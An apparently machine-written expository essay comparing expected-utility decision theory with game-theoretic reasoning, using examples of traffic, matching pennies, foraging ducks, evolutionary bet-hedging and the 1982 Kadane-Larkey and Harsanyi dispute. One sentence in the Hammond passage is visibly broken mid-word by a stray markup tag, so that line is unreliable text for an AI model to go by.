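# Uncertainty faced alone and uncertainty faced among others: expected-value decisions and game-theoretic reasoning

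## Expected value, games and the question at issue

Decision theory and game theory both study how to choose well when the results of a choice are uncertain. In decision theory, a single decider assigns a probability to each possible event and takes the act with the best average result. Game theory deals with several deciders, each of whose results depend on what all of them do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid foundations for both in one book in 1944, and the two fields still share most of their methods. Some of the people who use them disagree about whether someone facing other deciders can assign probabilities to their choices as she would to the weather.

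### Choosing under an uncertain sky

An outcome's utility is a number representing how much the decider values it, and an act's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker thinks that rain has probability 0.6. Her utilities are 10 for staying dry with her hands free, 5 for staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The spacing of the utilities matters as well as their order. If they were 8, 4 and 2 instead, she would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Utilities can also reflect unselfish preferences. A person who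 would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners has a higher utility for the gift.

The statistician Leonard Savage put the idea into its best-known form in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, there are states of the world, which the decider does not control and is unsure about, and there are consequences (or outcomes), which are what she cares about. An act is a rule that assigns a consequence to every state: "leave the umbrella" assigns a wet walk to rain and a pleasant one to no rain. The expected utility of an act f is then

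U(f) = sum over all states s of P(s) × u(f(s)),

where P(s) is the probability of the state and u the utility of what the act brings about in it. Savage did not assume the probabilities. He began with a person's preferences among acts and proved that, if they satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility scale, for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. One axiom requires her to be able to rank all acts without going round in circles. Another, the sure-thing principle, tells her to ignore any state in which the two acts she is comparing lead to the same consequence. The probabilities that come out are her own degrees of belief, so they can attach to an event that will happen only once. They can also attach to what another person will do.

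When she learns something, she revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a state is its old probability times the probability of the evidence in that state, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose the walker's barometer rises, as it does before 20% of wet days and 70% of dry ones. A rise followed by rain has probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and a rise followed by a dry day has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The overall probability of a rise is therefore 0.40, and the new probability of rain is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3. On the original utilities, leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 7 and taking it has 5, so she should leave it.

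### Rain and traffic

A driver sets out at dawn, alone on the road. The highway takes 30 minutes in dry weather and 50 in rain, and a back road takes 40 in either. If the probability of rain is 0.6, the highway takes 42 minutes on average, so she takes the back road. Her uncertainty is about nature, meaning things that do not react to anyone's reasoning.

Now suppose 1,000 drivers who have all read the same forecast face the same two roads at rush hour, and every 100 cars on a road add 2 minutes to the trip of everyone on it. If they all repeat the dawn driver's calculation, they all take the back road, which now takes 60 minutes, while the empty highway averages 42. A driver who foresees this takes the highway, but if everyone does the same, the highway averages 62 minutes and the back road is faster. The drivers face strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what other deciders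 will do when they may be reasoning about you. Unlike a weather forecast, a traffic forecast can become less accurate because people act on it.

Only one split of the traffic would last even if every driver knew about it. With 450 cars on the highway and 550 on the back road, both trips average 51 minutes, so no driver gains by switching.

### Games, best responses and mixing

That split is an equilibrium of a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game by its players, the acts open to each, and each player's utility for every combination of acts. A player's best response is the act with the highest expected utility, given what the others do or what the player believes they will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest.

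Matching pennies is the usual first example. Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, Ann wins 1 from Bob; if they differ, Bob wins 1 from Ann. If Ann shows heads, Bob's best response is tails. Ann's best response to tails is tails, Bob's best response to that is heads, and Ann's best response to heads is heads, which returns them to the start. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because whoever is losing wants to change.

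The stable outcome is a pair of mixed strategies, which are rules that choose among acts at random with fixed probabilities. If Ann shows heads with probability p, Bob expects 1 − 2p from showing heads and 2p − 1 from showing tails. When she shows heads 60% of the time, he gains an average of 0.2 a round by showing tails and loses 0.2 by showing heads, so he will show tails every time. He can exploit any value of p except 0.5. The same argument applies to Bob's strategy, so in equilibrium both show heads half the time.

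A player who mixes in equilibrium must be indifferent between the acts she mixes, because the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its acts. If heads were even slightly better for Ann than tails, she could raise the average by always showing heads, so the mixture would not be a best response. Bob mixes too, so Ann's probabilities have to keep him indifferent, which means they depend on his payoffs and not on hers. Suppose a bystander promises Ann 2 extra whenever both coins show heads. Ann must still show heads half the time, even though the bonus favours heads, because Bob's payoffs have not changed. Bob adjusts instead. If he shows heads with probability q, Ann is indifferent only when 3q − (1 − q) = (1 − q) − q, which gives q = 1/3.

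An indifferent player has no obvious reason to randomise at exactly the right rate, and game theorists disagree about how to interpret mixed strategies. Some take the randomising literally, while others treat Ann's mixed strategy as a description of Bob's uncertainty about a choice she makes without randomising.

Many games have several equilibria. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) uses one such game as its example throughout. A deterring power has threatened to retaliate if attacked and must decide whether to commit to the threat or bluff, while its adversary decides whether to attack. If the adversary attacks and the threat is real, each side loses 1,000. If the threat is real and no attack comes, the deterrer gains 1 and the adversary loses 1; if the adversary attacks a bluffer, these payoffs swap. If the deterrer bluffs and no attack comes,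 both get 0. Two pairs of fixed choices are equilibria: a real threat with no attack, and a bluff with an attack. With these payoffs, committing has the higher expected utility only if the deterrer puts the chance of an attack below one in a thousand, and it cannot work out from the equilibria alone whether the chance is that low.

### Private information and common knowledge

So far the players have known each other's payoffs. Two rival sellers who do not know each other's costs face a harder problem. The first seller's best price depends on what she believes about the second's costs, what she thinks he believes about hers, what she thinks he thinks she believes about his, and so on without end. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) avoids this regress by giving each player a type, which contains everything she privately knows: her payoffs,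 her resources and her information about the others. A lottery held before play is treated as having assigned the types. Every player knows the odds but sees only her own type. If the odds are 0.4 that both sellers have low costs, 0.4 that both have high costs, and 0.1 for each of the two unequal cases, a seller who finds that her own costs are low can use Bayes' rule to work out that her rival's are low with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and he can work out what she would infer. The result is called a Bayesian game, and the shared odds are called the common prior. The common prior is a strong assumption, since it means that players' beliefs differ only because they have received different information. It rules out two sellers who have seen the same evidence and still disagree. Harsanyi later extended the theory to such cases, though most of his paper leaves them out.

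Players must also know what the others know. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says so aloud, it is common knowledge. The difference can change what people do. Suppose two of the guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each guest can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy guests have wiped their faces. Everyone already knew that someone was messy, but the announcement makes it common knowledge. Each messy guest can now reason that if her own face were clean, the other would have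 seen no sauce and wiped at the first ring. Since neither does, both wipe at the second. Game theorists commonly assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge. A forecast broadcast to all drivers also comes close to being common knowledge, but the same forecast sent to each driver privately would not.

### Players in equilibrium maximise too

Game theory defines strategic reasoning in terms of expected value, so the two approaches are not opposed. In a Nash equilibrium, every player takes the act with the highest expected utility given what the others do, and Harsanyi built the same requirement into his Bayesian games, calling it the "Bayesian hypothesis". The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, went further and held that no special kind of rationality applies to games. He regarded other people's acts as "just facts about an uncertain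 world", on a level with natural disasters. On this view, Savage's formula applies to games, with other people's choices as the uncertain states of the world.

There is a technical obstacle, which Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, takes up. To find out what probabilities a person holds, a theorist varies her options and sees what she picks. Nature's "choice" of weather has no reason to shift when the options do. Other players may well shift, because a change in her options changes what they expect of her, so the thing she has beliefs about moves while the theorist is trying to measure the beliefs. Hammond's answer, which he takes from the economist Pierpaolo Battigalli, is to imagine an exact copy of the player who can bet on how the others will play but cannot affect them. The copy's bets reveal a set of probabilities, and since the player is just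 like her copy she must act on the same ones. This seems to me<br>

et the difficulty, but it establishes only that a player has probabilities about the others. It leaves open where she should get them.

A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why that gap matters. Ann and Bob want to meet at one of two places. Each gets 3 if both go to the first, 1 if both go to the second, and nothing if they go to different places. If Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either, the first place is worth 1.5 to her and the second 0.5, so she goes to the first. If Bob is sure that she will go to the second, he goes there. Both have correctly maximised expected utility given their beliefs, but they do not meet.

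### Four claims

Critics who object that expected value "ignores game theory" may have any of four claims in mind, each stronger than the one before.

1. A decider must include others' behaviour among the uncertain facts. A rush-hour driver who allows for rain and forgets the other cars has left out a large part of what decides her journey. She could put this right by counting cars for a month, without a thought for what their drivers are thinking.

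2. Her beliefs about others should be constrained by their rationality. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help with the harvest. The one whose corn ripens later sees that her neighbour, once she has helped him, will have nothing to gain by helping her, so she does not help. She has predicted him from his interests and needs no record of his past conduct. Whether players are obliged to form beliefs in this way was the subject of a dispute in 1982.

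3. Those beliefs should form an equilibrium, so that what each player expects of the others is what they do when they expect the same of her. For the drivers this picks out the split of 450 and 550. Correlated equilibrium, in which players follow private recommendations, is a looser version of the same demand.

4. The right thing to evaluate is a rule followed by the whole group, and not one individual's act. Hume's farmers would both do better under a rule of mutual help than they do by each reasoning alone.

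The fourth claim is easy to confuse with a plea for unselfishness. In the driver example, total travel time is lowest when 475 drivers take the highway and 525 take the back road, at 50,975 minutes compared with 51,000 at the equilibrium. Selfish drivers would not keep to the better split, because anyone on the highway could save about a minute by switching. But if every driver cared about the total instead of their own trip, none would want to switch, and the better split would itself be an equilibrium of individual choices. Expected utility theory already allows for drivers with such preferences.

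A more radical reason for evaluating rules is that people who reason alike may choose alike, so one person's choice is evidence about what the others will choose. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, your choice is similarly evidence about what someone else has done. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right nine times in ten has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Savage's approach treats the contents as a fixed state, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead weighted each outcome by its probability given the act. If the predictor is equally reliable about both choices, taking one box then has an expected value of $900,000, and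 taking both has an expected value of $101,000. A driver faces a milder form of the same choice if she thinks that everyone with her forecast will conclude whatever she concludes.

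## Worked models: foragers who compete and foragers who share the same luck

Foraging animals face the same problem as rush-hour drivers, since the best place for one may be a poor place for a crowd. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, the statistician and computer scientist Michael I. Jordan (2025) uses this to argue that maximising expected value is the wrong model for those who make decisions among others. He describes a mouse that has learned that the left branch of a maze has twice as much food as the right. A mouse that maximised its chance of eating would always go left. Real mice, and people in similar experiments, often go left about two-thirds of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, which means choosing each option in proportion to how often it brings a reward.

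A mouse foraging alone eats less often if it matches. Suppose food appears on the left in two trials out of three and on the right in the other. A mouse that always goes left eats in 67% of trials. A matching mouse goes left in two-thirds of trials and right in one-third, so its probability of eating is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or 56%.

Jordan answers that mice are not on their own. If they all go left, nobody eats the food on the right. If each goes left with probability 2/3, independently of the rest, both branches get visitors, and he describes the result as "high overall social welfare". In a podcast interview, Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), he tells the story with ducks on a lake and makes a stronger claim, that matching leads to "the maximum amount of food being eaten by everybody". No authority has to tell the ducks where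 to go. He also suggests, citing work by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo, that matching is an equilibrium that evolution has reached. His larger aim is to persuade engineers to design AI systems with the whole group of users in mind.

This story mixes two kinds of uncertainty. There is always grain on both sides of the lake, so a duck is uncertain only about where the other ducks will go, which is strategic uncertainty. In the maze example above, the food is on one side or the other, and the mouse doesn't know which, so its uncertainty is about nature.

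 Matching has a defence in each case, but the two defences rest on different calculations.

### Competing for two patches

On the lake, N ducks choose at the same moment between a rich patch holding 2 units of food and a poor patch holding 1. Ducks that land on the same patch divide its food equally, and a single duck can finish a patch. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, analyse this game for any number of patches. They consider only cases where every player uses the same strategy, because players who cannot communicate cannot agree on different roles. With equal sharing, the game has exactly one equilibrium of this kind.

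For two patches the equilibrium is easy to derive. Suppose every duck goes to the rich patch with probability p. Somebody eats the food there unless all N ducks stay away, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N, so on average the flock eats 2(1 − (1 − p)^N) at the rich patch. Each duck's part of this is one Nth. But a duck is at the rich patch only a fraction p of the time, so on the occasions when it does go there it eats, on average, 2(1 − (1 − p)^N)/(Np). The same reasoning gives (1 − p^N)/(N(1 − p)) for a visit to the poor patch. A duck that mixes in equilibrium must do equally well at both, and N cancels:

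2(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p = (1 − p^N)/(1 − p).

With two ducks this reduces to 4 − 2p = 1 + p, so p = 1 and both go to the rich patch. Half the food at the rich patch is as much as all the food at the poor one, so a duck with a single rival never gains by going to the poor patch. With three ducks the condition becomes p² − 7p + 5 = 0, which gives p ≈ 0.81. With ten, p is about 0.67, and it tends to 2/3 as the flock grows. In a very large flock, about pN ducks are at the rich patch and get 2/(pN) each, while those at the poor patch get 1/((1 − p)N) each. The two shares are equal when p = 2/3. Ecologists call such a spread, in which no animal would eat more by moving, an ideal free distribution.

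Jordan is therefore right that matching is an equilibrium if the flock is large. In a small flock, a selfish duck can exploit the matchers. If two ducks match, a third that always goes to the rich patch averages 0.96 units, compared with 0.88 if it matches too. If nine ducks match, a tenth that always goes to the rich patch averages 0.300 units instead of 0.298, a gain that seems negligible.

### The rule that feeds the flock best

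The claim about the maximum amount of food needs a separate calculation. If all the ducks use the same p, the flock eats on average

2(1 − (1 − p)^N) + (1 − p^N).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 − p) = 2^(1/(N − 1)). The best p is 2/3 for two ducks and about 0.52 for ten, and it approaches one half as the flock grows. Food goes to waste only when a patch gets no visitors, and a large flock best prevents that by dividing almost evenly.

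| Ducks | Equilibrium p | Food eaten in equilibrium | Food eaten if all match (p = 0.667) | Best common p | Food eaten at best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.000 | 2.333 | 0.67 | 2.333 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2.459 | 2.630 | 0.59 | 2.657 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 2.817 | 2.860 | 0.54 | 2.913 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.982 | 2.983 | 0.52 | 2.997 |

Equilibrium, matching and group welfare are three different things. With two ducks, matching is the best common rule but is not an equilibrium. In a very large flock, matching is an equilibrium in the limit, but the best rule is close to an even split. For flock sizes in between, matching is neither an equilibrium nor the best rule. The differences in food are small. Ten ducks eat more than 99% of the grain under any of the three rules, compared with two-thirds if they all crowd onto the rich patch. Jordan's milder phrase about high social welfare is therefore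 accurate, but the word "maximum" is not.

His stronger claim can hold if there is a limit on how much each duck can eat. Collet and Korman acknowledge that a lone visitor may be unable to consume everything it finds. Suppose the flock is very large and each of its N ducks can eat at most 3/N units, so that together they can eat exactly the whole supply. If too many ducks go to one patch, they can't all eat their fill, and food is left at the other. The flock eats everything only if two-thirds of it are at the rich patch, so matching maximises the total, at least to a very close approximation. Whether matching is best for the group therefore depends on how much a duck can eat, which isn't given in the story.

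Under the original assumptions, selfish ducks will not keep to the best common rule. If ten ducks use p = 0.52, a visit to the rich patch yields 0.38 units on average and a visit to the poor patch 0.21, so each would rather go to the rich one. Collet and Korman show that this conflict disappears if a player alone at a site gets its full value and players who meet at a site get nothing. The only common strategy in equilibrium is then the one that covers the most valuable sites, and they prove that no other reward rule in a broad class achieves this for every set of site values. Harsher rules that fine players for colliding also do worse.

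The reason is that a duck adds to the flock's total only when it reaches a patch that no other duck visits. The all-or-nothing rule rewards it only for those visits, while equal sharing also rewards it for grain that another duck would have eaten anyway. But the rule makes sense only if the reward is something other than the food. If ten ducks actually lost the grain whenever they met, each would get about 0.003 units, a hundredth of what it gets by sharing. In Collet and Korman's opening example, the group keeps everything its members find and rewards them with social status. Collet and Korman also have research grants in mind.

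### Equilibria without a coin

The flock can also reach an equilibrium without randomising. With ten ducks, seven at the rich patch and three at the poor one is an equilibrium. The seven get 2/7 ≈ 0.29 each and the three get 0.33 each, and any duck that moved would get 0.25. Six and four is not an equilibrium, because a duck at the poor patch could raise its share from 0.25 to 0.29 by moving. With a seven-three split, both patches are certain to have visitors, so the flock eats all 3 units, which is more than it would eat on average if every duck followed the same random rule, even the best one.

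Deciding who goes where is difficult because there are 120 ways to pick the three ducks, all of them equilibria, and each duck would rather be one of the three. Collet and Korman set such equilibria aside because their number grows exponentially with the number of players and choosing one takes coordination. This is a good reason if the ducks must all commit at once, but a weaker one if they can see each other and move, as they can on a real pond like the one in the biologist David Harper's well-known feeding experiment. If ten ducks arrive one at a time, and each goes where its share will be larger once it lands, they end up seven and three without coordinating.

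Collet and Korman also point out that a mixed strategy can describe a population in which no individual mixes. If two-thirds of the ducks in a region always prefer rich patches, the rest always prefer poor ones, and flocks form at random, then a duck faces the same odds as it would among ducks that each choose a rich patch with probability two-thirds. An observer who sees a flock divide two to one therefore learns very little about how any one duck chooses.

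In all of this, a duck need only maximise expected value. If it correctly predicts that six of the other nine will go to the rich patch, it expects 2/7 there and 1/4 at the poor patch, so it goes to the rich one. If it predicts seven, the figures are 1/4 and 1/3, so it goes to the poor one. A probabilistic forecast works just as well: the rich patch is better if each of the others will go there with probability 0.60, and the poor patch is better if the probability is 0.75. The optimising duck in Jordan's story makes a forecasting error, valuing a crowded patch as if it were empty, which a better forecast would correct.

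If the duck correctly forecasts the mixed equilibrium, it is indifferent between the patches, as in matching pennies, because each is worth 0.298 to it. But if all ten ducks break the tie the same way, they all land on the same patch and the forecast is wrong. Expected value does not explain how the flock reaches equilibrium.

### One event that hits everyone

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011), which Jordan cites for the evolution of matching, uses a model with no patches to share. Each individual lives for one period, chooses once between acts a and b, leaves some number of offspring and dies. The offspring inherit its behavior, which is a probability f of choosing a. A follow-up, *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), states that the individuals do not interact strategically, since one individual's choice has no effect on how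 many offspring another leaves.

In their main example, conditions favour a with probability 0.6, and then everyone who chose a has 3 offspring and everyone who chose b has none. With probability 0.4, the outcomes are reversed. The risk is correlated, meaning that one event, such as a drought or a hard winter, helps or harms everyone who made the same choice.

An individual that always chooses a has 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 offspring on average, more than the 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.56 of one that matches by choosing a 60% of the time. But a lineage that always chooses a dies out the first time a fails. In a large lineage of matchers, 60% choose a and 40% choose the alternative, so the lineage multiplies by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 when a succeeds and by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 when it fails. It never dies out, and its long-run growth per generation settles at 1.8^0.6 × 1.2^0.4 ≈ 1.53.

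For any f, the lineage multiplies by 3f or by 3(1 − f). Growth compounds, so what counts in the long run is the average of the logarithm of these factors:

0.6 log(3f) + 0.4 log(3(1 − f)).

The growth rate is largest where 0.6/f = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.6, the matching rule. Moving f from 0.6 towards 1 raises the average number of offspring but lowers the growth rate without limit.

| Chance of choosing a | Average offspring per individual | Long-run growth per generation |
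|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| 0.9 | 1.74 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | extinction |

A behavior can have the highest average number of descendants and still be certain to die out. After ten generations, a lineage that began with one individual and always chose a has an expected size of 1.8^10 ≈ 357. This average combines a 0.6% chance of 59,049 descendants with a 99.4% chance of none. A lineage of matchers that starts out large grows about 85-fold over ten generations on average, and about 70-fold in a typical run. The expected values are correct and favor always choosing a over any number of generations, but they describe almost none of the histories that could happen.

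A simulation by Brennan and Lo shows the same effect. Animals nest either in a valley, which is good in sun but floods in rain, or on a plateau, which is good in rain but bad in sun. The sun shines in 75% of generations. Five types, which differ in how often they choose the valley, start with ten members each. After thirteen sunny generations in a row, the type that always nests in the valley has 15,943,230 members, while the matching type, which chooses the valley 75% of the time, has 31,149. The valley type dies out when it rains in the next generation. By generation 25 there are about 174 million matchers, and the next most numerous type, which chooses the valley 90% of the time, has about 7 million members.

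For thirteen generations, the type that later died out outnumbered the matchers, the eventual winners, by as much as 500 to one. This did the matchers no harm because the model lets every type grow without limit. In a habitat with limited room, the larger group might have crowded them out before the rain came. This is my concern about the example rather than a result, but a separate simulation points in a similar direction. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* reports that risky choices do better as more types compete within a finite population.

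Exact matching also depends on the all-or-nothing payoffs. Brennan and Lo give a general formula that covers other payoffs. If the chance stays at 0.6 and a right choice still leaves 3 offspring, but a wrong choice leaves 1 instead of none, the lineage multiplies by 1 + 2f or 3 − 2f, and the best f rises to 0.7. If a wrong choice leaves 2 offspring, the best f is 1, so the lineage that always chooses the likelier act grows fastest. Evolution favours spreading bets only when being wrong is bad enough, and favours matching the odds exactly only in special cases. Brennan and Lo think this could explain why experimenters find matching in some settings and not in others.

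### Separate luck

The case for matching disappears if each individual has its own event, independent of everyone else's, with the same 0.6 chance that a pays off. Predators may create this sort of risk, since one animal's bad encounter need not coincide with another's. In a large lineage that always chooses a, about 60% of the members have 3 offspring in every generation and the rest have none, so the lineage grows by a steady factor of 1.8, compared with 1.56 for the matching lineage. Even if the lineage that always chooses a has only ten members, the chance that all of them fail in the same generation is about one in 10,000.

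When risks are independent, the behavior that is best for the individual also grows fastest in the long run, because good and bad luck average out within each generation instead of over many. Brennan and Lo calculate that a population with the best behavior under independent risk grows 17.6% faster per generation than one with the best behavior under correlated risk, although each individual faces the same odds. After 50 generations, the first population is about 3,325 times the size of the second.

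Variable results are an evolutionary danger when all individuals of a type do badly together, rather than whenever each individual's results vary. Grafen gives an example in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*. Wet and dry generations are equally likely, and offspring suited to one die in the other. One type of mother produces half her brood for each kind of weather. Another tosses her own coin and produces her whole brood for wet or for dry. The second mother's results are far more variable, but in a very large population the two types do equally well, because half of the coin-tossers' offspring are always suited to the weather.

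### Logarithms, and whose interest counts

A defender of expected utility can reply that the theory never required anyone to maximise the average number of offspring. If a decider's utility is the logarithm of the size of her lineage, she maximises exactly the expression above, so she chooses f = 0.6. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so she will not accept any risk of extinction. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, confirms that when all the risk is shared, maximising the expected logarithm of reproductive output leads to the choices that evolution favours.

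I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but the utility has to belong to the lineage. An individual in Brennan and Lo's example who took the logarithm of her own number of offspring would assign both acts an expected utility of minus infinity, since either may leave her with none. Okasha also shows that logarithmic utility fails when some of the risk is shared and some is not. In an example he takes from the economist Arthur Robson, one coin toss decides whether everybody in population A has 9 offspring or everybody has 1. In population B, each individual tosses her own coin for 8.5 or 1. In the long run, A grows by a factor of 3 per generation and B by 4.75. Yet any utility that depends only on one's own number of offspring, and increases with it, ranks A above B.

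The remedy Okasha discusses, which he credits to Philip Curry and to Grafen, is to let utility depend on an individual's offspring relative to the population average. In Brennan and Lo's example, if a fraction f of the population chooses a, the average in a good period is 3f, and an individual who chose a has 1/f times the average. Her expected relative success is therefore 0.6/f, and for b it is 0.4/(1 − f). These are the shares that ducks in a very large flock would get from patches worth 0.6 and 0.4. The two values are equal at f = 0.6, so nobody gains by switching at that point.

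The two defences of matching agree when success is measured relative to the rest of the population. Lineages compete for a share of the future population, and a choice that few others have made brings a large gain in share when it succeeds. Grafen proves more generally that the behavior that grows fastest is also the solution to a game where each individual maximises its expected relative success. This vindicates Jordan's description of matching as an equilibrium, but not his account of it as a way to get more food eaten. It also explains how Brennan and Lo can say that their individuals do not interact, since none affects how many offspring another has, while Okasha says that shared risk always brings in a strategic element, since each affects what share of the population another's offspring make up.

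If an individual's interest is the number of its own offspring, matching leaves those who choose b worse off, with 1.2 on average against 1.8, and some biologists have called their behavior altruistic. Grafen rejects this, because by the relative measure both choices do equally well. He also objects to treating the lineage as the decider, since the set of all individuals with a given genotype "does not make decisions". Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) take a compatible view in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*. They argue that matching looks as if evolution had selected it for the good of the group, but that it requires only individuals who behave mindlessly and whose fortunes are correlated.

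A person deciding what to do also faces the question of whether she should want what evolution rewards. Investors have long argued about the Kelly criterion, a close relative of the matching rule that sizes bets to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that this is right only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, and Brennan and Lo accept the point for investors. Someone who valued each extra descendant as much as the last would always choose a, for the sake of the 0.6% chance of 59,049. That strikes me as a strange thing to want, but it involves no mistake in arithmetic and is consistent with game theory.

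Neither defence applies to a person who is guessing, alone and for small stakes, which of two lights will come on. She has no rivals for the prize, her losses do not compound, and nobody else shares her bad luck, so she should pick the more likely light every time. If she doesn't, *To maximize or randomize?*, an experimental study of financial choices, suggests that she may be applying a habit that evolved under shared risk to a risk that is hers alone.

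## Where beliefs about other players should come from

A duck choosing between two patches of grain can work out where to land once it has a forecast of what the rest of the flock will do. Expected utility theory explains how to use such a forecast but gives almost no guidance on how to form one. This gap matters a good deal when predicting another person's choice, but hardly at all when predicting the weather, because records and barometers soon bring different people's beliefs together. A 1982 dispute in the journal *Management Science* concerned how to form beliefs about other people's choices.

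### The 1982 exchange

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, asked what becomes of game theory if probabilities are personal degrees of belief. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had instead insisted on probability as "frequency in the long run", in a passage that opens the paper's reprint in a book by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999). On that view, an opponent's choice on a single occasion has no probability, so a theory of games has to use something else in its place. Savage's theory, published ten years after von Neumann and Morgenstern's, allowed such a choice to have a probability by treating probability as a personal degree of belief.

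The philosopher Isaac Levi summarises Kadane and Larkey's case in *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium* (1997). It comes down to three premises.

1. A rational player has probabilities for the uncertain events that affect her, and takes the act with the highest expected utility.
2. The other players' moves are events of this kind.
3. No principle of rationality settles what the probabilities should be. Whether the others maximise expected utility, what they want and what they think of her are all questions of fact, which she should answer with whatever evidence she has.

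If the premises are right, rational players can reach an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium and is not picked out by any of the other "solution concepts" game theorists use to identify rational play. Kadane and Larkey did not object to working out what a player should do if her opponents maximise expected utility, but they denied that rationality requires her to believe that they do.

Some familiar distinctions also matter little on this view. Whether a player has one opponent or nine, and whether or not one side's gain is the other's loss, she needs a single set of probabilities for what the others may do. Whether she plays once or many times matters more than in the usual theory, because earlier rounds are evidence of how the others will play.

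Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He argued that solution concepts define rational action when all the players expect each other to act rationally. Such players know something important about their opponents, and he thought Kadane and Larkey were ignoring it. He added that even when players do not expect complete rationality, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

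This does not by itself contradict Kadane and Larkey, who told players to use all their evidence, including any evidence that an opponent is rational. The two sides disagree about whether the players' rationality is part of a game's description or must be established like any other fact, and about how much knowing that an opponent is rational narrows a player's beliefs.

Kadane and Larkey replied in the same issue, and Harsanyi closed the exchange with a rejoinder, each about a page long. Their longer papers of the following year show why they disagreed. In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), Kadane and Larkey complained that students of decision-making often confuse normative statements, about what people should do, with positive ones, about what they do. The two are easy to confuse in a game. Ann's best act depends on what Bob will actually do, and a theory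 of what both of them ought to do predicts Bob's move only if he follows the theory.

Harsanyi (1983), in *Bayesian decision theory, subjective and objective probabilities, and acceptance of empirical hypotheses*, called for a richer theory with rational criteria for choosing prior probabilities. He discussed several criteria, including the principle of indifference, which treats cases as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them, and a ranking of hypotheses by simplicity. Kadane and Larkey's third premise is incompatible with treating such criteria as binding.

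*Management Science* also published three notes on the dispute in 1983. Kahan (1983), in *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but thought their differences substantial enough to matter to managers. Roth and Schoumaker (1983), in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, brought in empirical results. Both sides needed these, because Kadane and Larkey held that beliefs about opponents should rest on evidence, and Harsanyi's strongest argument applies only where players actually expect rationality. Michael Rothkopf, in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983), proposed models of competitive bidding in which rivals partly analyse the game and partly respond to other things. Such rivals don't fit well with either Harsanyi's assumption of full rationality or predictions based only on an opponent's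 record.

### Where the advice differs

A game from *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) lets us compare the two methods. Bob chooses top or bottom while Ann chooses left or right. Each cell gives Bob's payoff and then Ann's.

| | Ann: left | Ann: right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob: top | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Bob: bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Bob earns 1 more from top than from bottom, whatever Ann does. If Ann assumes Bob is rational, she expects him to play top, and her best response is left. Top and left form the game's only equilibrium.

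If Ann follows Kadane and Larkey, she starts by asking how people in Bob's position behave. Let b be her probability that he chooses bottom. Left is then worth 2 − b to her and right is worth 1 + b, so she should go right if b is above one half. Suppose she has watched a hundred strangers play Bob's part and seventy chose bottom. With b = 0.7, right is worth 1.7 and left 1.3. If only ten had chosen bottom, left would be worth 1.9 and right 1.1, and the two methods would agree. The methods disagree only if Ann has strong evidence that Bob will act against his own interest as given in the table.

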